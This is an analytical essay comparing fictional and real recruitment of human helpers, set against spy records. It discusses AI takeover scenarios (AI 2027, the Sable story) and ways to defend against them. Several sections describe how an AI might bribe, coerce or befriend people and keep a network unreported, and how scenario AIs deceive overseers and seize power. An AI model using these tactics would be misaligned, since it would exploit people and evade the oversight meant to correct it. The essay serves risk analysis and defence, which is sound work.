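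Spy novels may also overstate how often spies are recruited rather than volunteer. Peake (2004) reviews *The Great Game*, in which Frederick Hitz, a former inspector general of the CIA, compares spy fiction with real cases. Hitz illustrates the recruitment cycle with a David Ignatius novel in which a CIA officer slowly wins the trust of the deputy chief of Fatah's intelligence service. But Hitz suggests that the cycle is largely theoretical, and that most people who spied for the CIA or the KGB during the Cold War volunteered. The CIA had not noticed Popov, the Soviet officer with a wife and a mistress, until he dropped a letter into an American's car in Vienna.

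Fiction most clearly neglects recruitment by friends and relatives. They recruited 30 of the 87 Americans who did not volunteer, but none of the twelve fictional helpers whom somebody approached. There is less than a 1% chance that twelve people drawn at random from those 87 Americans would include nobody recruited by a friend or relative. Baltar's lover recruits him, but the coding treats her as a handler because she works for the Cylons. Counting her as a friend would weaken the result a little, but fiction would still fall short. In Europe, wives, partners and colleagues often join in after a spy is recruited. Breached.company lists a separate type of spy, the intermediary, who carries messages or manages logistics and is often a relative of the main spy.

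In five entries (25%), the humans began helping without knowing whom they served: Case, Jerry, Rachel, Baltar and the employees of Avogadro. Nobody has a comparable figure for real spies. Herbig's tables do not separate people like Bergersen, who thought his secrets were going to Taiwan, from those who knew who was receiving theirs. The European researchers report that some disposable recruits are unwitting, but not how many.

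### Two expectations that fail

By this count, fiction doesn't exaggerate how often people act from belief. Ideology is the strong motive for 20% of the helpers and 25% of the spies, and the Sect are the only helpers who worship a machine outright. Fictional believers do behave more dramatically than real ones, and their robes and prayers could make belief seem a more common motive than it is.

The other expectation is that fiction neglects people who resent their employer. None of the twenty fictional humans acts mainly from such a grievance, compared with 13% of the spies. But about one in twenty random samples of twenty real spies would also include nobody with that main motive, and the result is unremarkable if we count Anderson, the sidelined television reporter, who comes close. Breached.company describes career disappointment as a recurrent factor in the European cases, so writers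 have real examples to draw on. Twenty entries are too few to show that they avoid the subject.

Small payments are a better example of a motive that fiction neglects. None of the twenty fictional characters helps a machine for a small sum, while 28 of the 172 American spies whose payments are known were paid less than $10,000, ten of them less than $1,000. A random sample of twenty from those 172 would miss all 28 only about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough because Case's repaired nerves and Cypher's simulated fortune have no clear dollar value, but neither seems small.

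### Why writers reach for threats

A threat lets a writer show what the machine can do. When ARIIA changes every traffic light on Jerry's route, the audience learns about its reach and Jerry's position at once. A bribe shows much less about the machine, since any rich person could offer one. Money ranks low in Noessel's survey of AI on screen, which is weak support for this explanation.

Writers also inherit an image of AI as an enemy. Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, who recalls that every article about the group's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". It is harder to imagine a ruthless machine that threatens people negotiating an hourly rate with them, which is roughly what agents on RentAHuman do.

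Payment also makes a dull scene unless the price is extraordinary. Burkett says that a case officer spends many hours preparing for meetings and writing them up for every hour on the street, and that the recruit's life is usually just as dull. Kuo's purchases of "opinion papers" from Fondren would be hard to make dramatic on screen. A scene in which one friend recruits another has a different problem, because it leaves out the AI.

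Coercion also keeps characters sympathetic. The audience is meant to care about Forbin, Jerry and Rachel, and a threat lets them do terrible things without becoming villains. Real spies can benefit from the same excuse, as Metsavas did. If some spies claim coercion falsely, the true share of coerced spies among the Americans is below 2%, and fiction exaggerates coercion by more than it appears to.

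Nobody has tested these explanations. Stories without AI also use coercion heavily, which counts against the explanations that depend on the machine. Burkett says coercion is familiar as a reason for spying from "countless movies" and counterintelligence training films, including one that the US Defense Department made in 1954. Peake mentions Eric Ambler's novel *A Coffin for Dimitrios*, in which a man's gambling makes him easy to control. AI stories may simply have borrowed the blackmailer from spy stories. Coding the recruits in a hundred spy novels under the same rules would test this. If a quarter of them were coerced, we would not need an explanation that depends on the machine.

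Stories of sexual entrapment in particular seem to become exaggerated as people retell them. One of Hitz's real cases is Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine in Moscow whose lover worked for the KGB. Peake noticed that Hitz, a former inspector general, says Lonetree was induced to open the embassy's vault to Soviet agents, then says on a later page that it did not happen as people first thought.

Hitz thinks the main fault of fiction is that it simplifies. Kirkus Reviews' *The Great Game* quotes him as finding fictional spies "not nearly as complex in character" as real ones. The fictional helpers aren't simpler by number of motives, since 13 of the 20 have more than one, compared with 109 of the 209 real spies. But Hitz means contradictions in character. His example, in Harvard Law School's *Frederick P. Hitz ’64 Writes the Book on the Fact and Fiction*, is Robert Hanssen, a conservative Catholic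 with six children who opposed communism, lived frugally, gave lavish presents to a stripper and spied for Moscow. Readers would expect a novelist to explain such a man, while a biographer only has to show that he existed. Letters in a table can't record that kind of contradiction in either group. Hitz left out Ian Fleming and similar authors, so his judgement is about fairly good novels.

The closest evidence on whether such stories change what people expect concerns methods of intelligence work. In the Hoover Institution's *How Fake Spies Ruin Real Intelligence*, Zegart describes two national surveys from 2012 and 2013, each of about 1,000 Americans. Among frequent viewers of spy films and television, 38% thought it right to waterboard suspected terrorists, compared with 28% of infrequent viewers. However, people who approve of waterboarding may simply enjoy such programmes. Zegart's stronger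 evidence is an admission by Diane Beaver, a military lawyer who ran meetings at Guantanamo Bay in 2002 to think up interrogation techniques. She said that the hero of the series *24*, who tortures people to stop attacks, "gave people lots of ideas". No comparable study covers viewers' beliefs about why a person would help an AI.

### When the machine already rules

Spies may be the wrong comparison for a quarter of the sample. A spy betrays a working government to a foreign power that has to hide, but Forbin, the Sect, the goodlife, the Greys and Cypher live where machines already rule or are winning. Three of those five entries are coerced, compared with two of the other fifteen, Jerry and Rachel, who both come from *Eagle Eye*. The finding that fiction exaggerates coercion therefore mostly reflects stories of conquest, for which records of American spies are a poor standard.

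Case and Mosely start for a reward but face threats once they have accepted it, so coercion still plays a part for four of the fifteen characters, compared with 5% of the spies. Money also remains scarce, with two of the fifteen.

Occupied countries are a closer comparison for the five. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, summarises a distinction that the historian Stanley Hoffmann drew in 1968 in his work on France during the Second World War. In "state collaboration", a government such as the one at Vichy cooperates out of necessity, to keep order and the economy going, which the occupier also wants. In "collaborationism", individuals choose to cooperate because they agree with the occupier's ideas. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and many of the most extreme collaborators thought of themselves as patriots.

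Forbin, who serves Colossus while resisting it, fits the first type, and the Sect fits the second. The Germans had little interest in giving power to extremists as long as the traditional elites cooperated and kept order. Colossus similarly keeps Forbin in his post while the Sect preaches.

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it demanded more food, weapons and workers from its European partners, while resistance movements grew. The old elites gradually withdrew or cooperated less effectively, and committed collaborators took their places, entering the French government in December 1943. In the Colossus novels, by contrast, the Sect grows in years of peace and plenty, and by then Forbin has come to accept the computer. Jones imagined an occupier that keeps its promises, so he did not need a crisis to force moderate officials out.

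Hoffmann's first type depends on an interest that both sides share, so it doesn't fit the goodlife, because berserkers want everyone dead. Greenleaf is closer to a prisoner who helps the guards.

The Greys have a resistance they could join, so their closest parallel is a civil war. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) collects evidence from dozens of such wars on why civilians help one side, and fear is a common reason. By one estimate, at least 80% of those who joined the Soviet partisans after spring 1942 did so unwillingly or for lack of an alternative. A Kurdish villager who served in a Turkish militia said that the homes of men who refused were burned. Kalyvas adds that claims of coercion can be self-serving in these accounts too. Still, five coerced helpers in twenty would not look excessive by comparison.

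Fiction's neglect of families looks worse, however, because a Grey would probably have a cousin who was also a Grey. Between 37% and 58% of the men were brothers in the Irish Republican Army battalions that one historian examined for 1916 to 1923. Former fighters for the Nicaraguan contras had an average of five relatives in the same army.

Few people in civil wars are committed to either side. Kalyvas cites a rule of thumb that only about 5% of a population actively supports the fighters. Kenneth Matthews, a BBC correspondent whom Greek communist rebels kidnapped in 1948, thought that no more than 1% of the people in rebel territory really favoured the rebels, but that most would settle down if they believed the rebels had come to stay. Colossus likewise predicts that self-interest will win people over, but the novels give more attention to the people who worship it than to those who would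 simply get used to it.

A Basque man quoted by Kalyvas observed that someone on the losing side can join the winners only by informing against his friends. Cypher makes this bargain with Agent Smith, and also asks for steak and a fortune.

Kalyvas's evidence also casts doubt on the tally. Scholars of rebellion have variously listed five, eight and twenty-seven motives, and he thinks searching for a single overriding one is likely to mislead. Among the men from Marseille who joined the Waffen-SS, as many as 80% had mixed motives. One joined after he gambled away his week's pay and his mother threatened to send him to live with his father. Kalyvas prefers to study people's actions rather than their motives.

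He would distrust the coding of a strong motive for each helper. His objection applies less to the columns for motives of any strength, which also show the gaps in money and coercion. He is probably right about the Greys, though. A former Viet Cong fighter, asked whether he had joined voluntarily, replied that one could not say he had and could not say he hadn't, and a second coder could reasonably give the same answer for the Greys.

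## How should a scenario with human helpers be judged?

Kalyvas prefers to study what people do before asking why, and this approach also suits scenarios about future AI. A scenario contains claims that certain people will do certain things for a machine. Readers can compare each claim with cases in which people did something similar, but the cases most readers remember come from films.

### What a story can show

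Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, calls the mistake of reasoning from such cases "generalization from fictional evidence". LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* dates his first use of the phrase to a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) notes that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance, while a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people into pods, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped most of the work, which is deciding which of countless possibilities deserve attention. Viewers know the film is fiction, but they reason from it as if it were history from a planet much like Earth.

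On this view, Jerry Shaw's obedience in *Eagle Eye* is no evidence that people would obey a threatening voice on the phone, because a screenwriter decided that Jerry would obey. Yudkowsky adds that correcting for fiction's known distortions isn't enough. Compared with real spying, fiction has too many threats and too little money, but removing some of the blackmail from a film and adding a salary wouldn't turn it into a forecast, because the story would still be invented.

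Wei Dai replied in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) that fiction can provide insight even if it provides little evidence. Its main use is to suggest a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and should have taken seriously. For example, a security officer who thinks of helpers as traitors might overlook employees who install servers because an email told them to. Reading *Avogadro Corp* would suggest this possibility, but would give the officer no reason to think it likely. One commenter answered that such ideas should come from serious analysis, since storytellers look for what will entertain. Experts who write scenarios try to provide that analysis, but each scenario, like a story, has to follow a single line of events.

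### Six questions

The comparison between fiction and the records suggests questions to ask of any scenario, whether a screenwriter or a research group wrote it.

1. What does the helper know? A person may know that the employer is an AI without knowing that no human controls it, or know both without knowing what the task is for.
2. Which motive does the scenario rely on, and how common is it in the records? Money was common among the American spies and coercion was rare. A scenario can use a rare motive once, but one that needs it many times should explain why.
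3. Does the AI already hold power over the helper? If it doesn't, spies are the right comparison. If it does, occupied countries and civil wars are closer.
4. How many people must agree, and what access does each of them need? Finding someone to photograph a street is much easier than finding someone to open a locked server room.
5. How many people must stay silent? The number includes everyone who refused.
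6. Would the outcome change if the helpers refused? If they only speed things up, a weak account of their motives does little damage to the conclusion.

### The arithmetic of silence

If an AI approaches N people, and each independently reports it with probability r, the chance that nobody reports is (1−r)^N. The table gives this chance for three reporting rates invented for illustration. The spy records can't supply real rates because they leave out people who reported an approach and never spied.

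| People approached | r = 10% | r = 0.5% | r = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 61% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.7% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 37% |

A plan that involves a thousand people is therefore either hopeless or fairly safe, depending on a rate that nobody could guess to within a factor of fifty. N also has to include the people who refuse. If one person in fifty accepts, a plan that needs twenty helpers requires approaching a thousand people. Volunteers don't add refusals to the count, because they come forward on their own.

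Paying people for tasks whose purpose they don't know lowers r because they have seen no crime to report. According to JURIST, errands on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, include checking that a shop address exists, holding up a street sign for a photograph and filming an ordinary hour of one's day. Someone whose idea of a machine's helper comes from *Eagle Eye* may be even less likely to suspect a polite offer of $25.

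Threats may raise r, because the target knows at once that something is wrong and has a reason to want the handler caught. The effect depends on whether the target is more afraid of the threat or of reporting. Metsavas, the Estonian officer, kept quiet for about a decade because he thought reporting would be worse for him than spying.

A few people who are likely to report can reduce the chance of silence more than many people who are unlikely to. If 1,000 people run harmless errands and r is 0.01% for each, the chance that nobody reports is 90%. If ten of them are threatened instead, and r is 10% for each of those ten, the chance falls to 32%. Adding one blackmailed official to a large network of errand-runners may make a scenario much less plausible.

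A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. Suppose that 5% of the people approached notice something wrong, a fifth of those tell somebody, and the person they tell takes one report in a hundred seriously. The rate of effective reports is then 0.01%. If the person they tell takes half of the reports seriously, the rate is 0.5%, and the chance that a thousand approaches stay secret falls from 90% to 0.7%, even though the people approached behave the same way.

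The formula's weakest assumption is that helpers act independently. If one AI sends similar messages to thousands of people, a single report gives investigators something to search for, and a news story makes other recipients look again at what they did. A large network is therefore more fragile than the formula implies. But people who receive the same innocent-looking task may all miss its purpose for the same reason, and then a thousand of them are hardly more likely to expose the plan than one.

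### What changes when the handler is a machine

The records describe human handlers. A machine could deal with thousands of people at once, would never lose patience, and could hide what it is. It would also share no country, family or faith with the people it needs. These differences would make some motives easier for a machine to use and others harder.

Scale and anonymity matter most when the helper's motive is money. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), writes that a superintelligent AI could get people to act by paying them. As proof that an AI can acquire money, he cites Truth Terminal, an AI social media persona whose cryptocurrency wallet was nominally worth $51 million. The employer might also look ordinary. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal scholar Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces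 its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares. Dan-Cohen argued that it would still legally be a company.

However, most errands give no access to anything valuable. An employee with access risks prison and can't make an anonymous payer keep a promise. Germany paid Bazna in forged banknotes, but he at least knew who was paying him. Small payments therefore make it plausible that an AI could recruit many people for errands, but much less plausible that it could bribe a particular engineer.

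An AI that recruits people through ideology has a serious handicap because it shares no loyalty with them. Many people sympathize with sentient AI but few act on it, so an open appeal for the AI's freedom would probably move only a small number. The AI could use a false flag, posing as an ally of a cause people already believe in, as Russian handlers did with white supremacists. But a sincere believer would likely become an informant as soon as he discovered the trick.

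Coercion is more plausible if the AI already holds power. A model with access to private messages could search for secrets on a far larger scale than any human blackmailer, and it couldn't go to prison. But Metsavas's handlers had a state behind them. An anonymous voice with no police force can only threaten exposure and perhaps fraud, and the victim has no reason to believe that obeying will end the threats. These objections no longer apply once a machine controls weapons or food, as Colossus and Skynet do.

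A chatbot's patience helps it most when it recruits people through ego or attachment. It can listen to the same complaint every night, which no case officer would do, and it never has to hand a recruit over to a colleague. But the company that runs a model can withdraw it, and users attached to GPT-4o protested to OpenAI openly. People whose chatbots flattered them by saying they had a special mission mostly published the results. Such helpers may be easy to find but useless for anything secret.

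### *AI 2027*

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It has had millions of readers, according to Rodriguez and Cox. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems come to do its research. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and a successor to OpenBrain's AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

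The most conventional human helper in AI 2027 works for China. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals OpenBrain's model using the access of a "friendly, coerced, or unwitting insider". The records of real spies apply directly here because the handler is an ordinary intelligence service. They suggest adding an insider who does it for money, unless "friendly" already covers him. Even though it was written as a forecast, the scenario seems to leave out payment, as fiction does.

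The people who matter most to the AI are its employers. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. The company has already sidelined or fired staff sympathetic to AI safety, partly because it feared such a leak. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

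The odds of keeping a secret don't matter here, because the secret is out and the plan continues. Only six people have to agree, and nobody bribes or blackmails them. They know what the model is and have heard the case against it, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. They act out of loyalty to their own side and some commercial interest, so they don't see themselves as betraying anyone. Records of spies have no figure for such people. The closest match is the employees in *Avogadro Corp* who help the AI by doing their ordinary work, though the committee has had far more warning. Because these motives are so common, the vote is the most believable help that any AI receives in these stories.

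Refusal would also have mattered, since two changed votes would have reversed the result. The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent runaway AI development. The majority acts out of fear of a rival, and such a deal removes that fear.

After the vote, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which gains influence by giving excellent advice and quietly trading favours among politicians. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it is extremely sure it won't be caught. This fits the records, where blackmail is rare. Most officials with access talk to it for hours every day, and the thought of losing it feels partly like losing a best friend. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would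 work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

The scenario's claim about motives is reasonable, because relying on a good adviser requires a much weaker motive than betraying one's country. Its pace is harder to accept. Congress is sending out subpoenas in October, and by December its most powerful members have access to the AI. In the records of real spies, attachment to a handler usually grows over many meetings, though none of those handlers was available all day, as the AI is.

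In the scenario, workers move to new industrial zones in 2028 for very high salaries and build factories to Agent-5's instructions. They know that an AI directs them, but they don't know its aims. Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy by then, so even a worker who learned the truth would have few people to tell. Human devotion to an AI is common in films but hardly appears here. An activist who wants to free the AI appears only in a trap, a situation that OpenBrain's safety staff can invent to see how the model reacts.

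### The Sable story

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about a fictional AI called Sable, made by a company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, copies of Sable running on customers' networks begin to cooperate, steal the model and set up a hidden copy. Over the following months, Sable and a smaller public version gather resources and recruit people, until an engineered disease kills a tenth of humanity and removes resistance to automation.

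In this scenario, the AI does need help from strangers. Sable befriends isolated people, works through human stand-ins on social media, influences lobbyists and supplies criminals with software. It tries to bribe researchers, and blackmail is one of several ways it might obtain computing power. This mixture is closer to the records of real spies than the twenty fictional helpers are, since Sable relies more on money and attachment than on threats. Most of its helpers also seem to be unwitting, so a small motive is enough. The clearest example is a group of neighbours who play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, one of several accidents that let the disease spread. Few real spies acted mainly for thrills, but a thrill is a more plausible motive for accepting a dare than for espionage.

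The bribed researchers are less convincing. They are qualified people with something to lose, and an offer of money for laboratory access is plainly suspicious, so anyone who refused could report it. Sable also pursues legal routes, such as promoting laboratory automation, that don't require anyone to betray an employer. A scientist arrested after the outbreak insists that he was trying to make a beneficial virus and that his AI had suggested it. He believed he was helping, as many real spies say they did, which is a plausible motive for someone who would have refused a bribe.

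Mowshowitz notes that at many points Sable tries several tactics and it doesn't matter which of them works. Trying several makes success more likely, but it also involves more people. Suppose there are five independent tactics, each with a 30% chance of working and each requiring approaches to 200 people who report at a rate of 0.1%. Trying one gives a 30% chance of success and an 82% chance that nobody reports. Trying all five raises the chance that at least one works to 83%, but lowers the chance that nobody reports to 37%. If a single report would end the plan, the overall chance of success rises only from about 25% to 31%.

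Reviewers mainly disagree about whether a report would stop Sable. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds it seriously implausible that intelligence agencies always blame Sable's attacks on human hackers and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Mowshowitz also considers the lack of a coordinated response one of the story's hard steps. But he expects that in reality many people would suspect something and that it would change little, much as people kept adding lead to petrol despite clear warnings. The story's arrested scientist supports Mowshowitz's point, because he names the AI but the logs show that his model had repeatedly warned him against the plan.

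Kraus is more persuasive on whether people would notice, since many people already watch for AI misbehaviour. Mowshowitz's doubt about whether noticing would help is harder to dismiss, and in *AI 2027* people notice a leak but it doesn't help. On the book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the carelessness of the company and of humanity is one of the weakest points in their story.

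They also say the helpers aren't essential. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the story. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have skipped the months of recruiting. The plausibility of a bribe is therefore not evidence for or against their argument that superhuman AI would win. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* that the book offers parables and the Sable story where a reader would expect evidence. The objection is fair to the extent that readers are convinced by the plot, which is the error Yudkowsky described in 2007. The book's coda calls the details speculative and presents only the ending as a prediction.

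### Protective measures

Each motive points to a different defence. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts security measures by when they apply. Screening comes before an organisation trusts someone, monitoring and "aftercare" come afterwards, and governance supports both. Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most known insiders turn after they join, so screening alone is not enough. They also warn that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, so the measures below are reasonable inferences from the cases, and their effects are unknown.

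| Motive | Measure it points to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Checks on who is paying | Small sums and cryptocurrency |
| Ideology | Limits on what one person can do alone; open ways to raise moral concerns | Believers leave few traces |
| Coercion | Confidential reporting without punishment | Fear for relatives |
| Ego and resentment | Care for aggrieved staff | Most aggrieved people never betray anyone |
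| Attachment | Monitoring of the AI's side of the conversation | Loss of privacy |
| Ordinary work | Confirming unusual instructions through a separate channel | Slower work |

Requesters on RentAHuman often check who the workers are, but not the reverse, so payment checks would have to cover requesters. According to Becher, the site releases payment through cryptocurrency, the payment company Stripe or its own credits. Requiring the platform to identify the requester before releasing money would protect workers who want to know who they are working for, but it would do little if the AI had persuaded or deceived a real person into posting the task.

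Reporting channels matter most when a helper is coerced, since a blackmailer has power only while the secret is kept. A promise of leniency for people who come forward early might have changed Metsavas's choice, but it could also tempt some real spies to invent a threat. Reporting works for unwitting helpers only if they know that an odd errand is worth mentioning and the person they tell compares it with others.

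Looking after aggrieved staff is the cheapest measure, but organisations can easily do the opposite. Kampiles sold a satellite manual after the CIA refused him a transfer. When OpenBrain fires its safety sympathisers in *AI 2027*, it removes the people most likely to report a dangerous model and gives them a grievance.

Monitoring the AI may work better than monitoring people, especially when its human helpers have done nothing wrong. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously review a more capable system's memory, emails and other output for signs of malice. The review and the reporting channel must both be independent of the system being monitored. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and Agent-5 has access to the company's internal messages, so an employee who emailed a suspicion to a colleague would also be alerting the AI.
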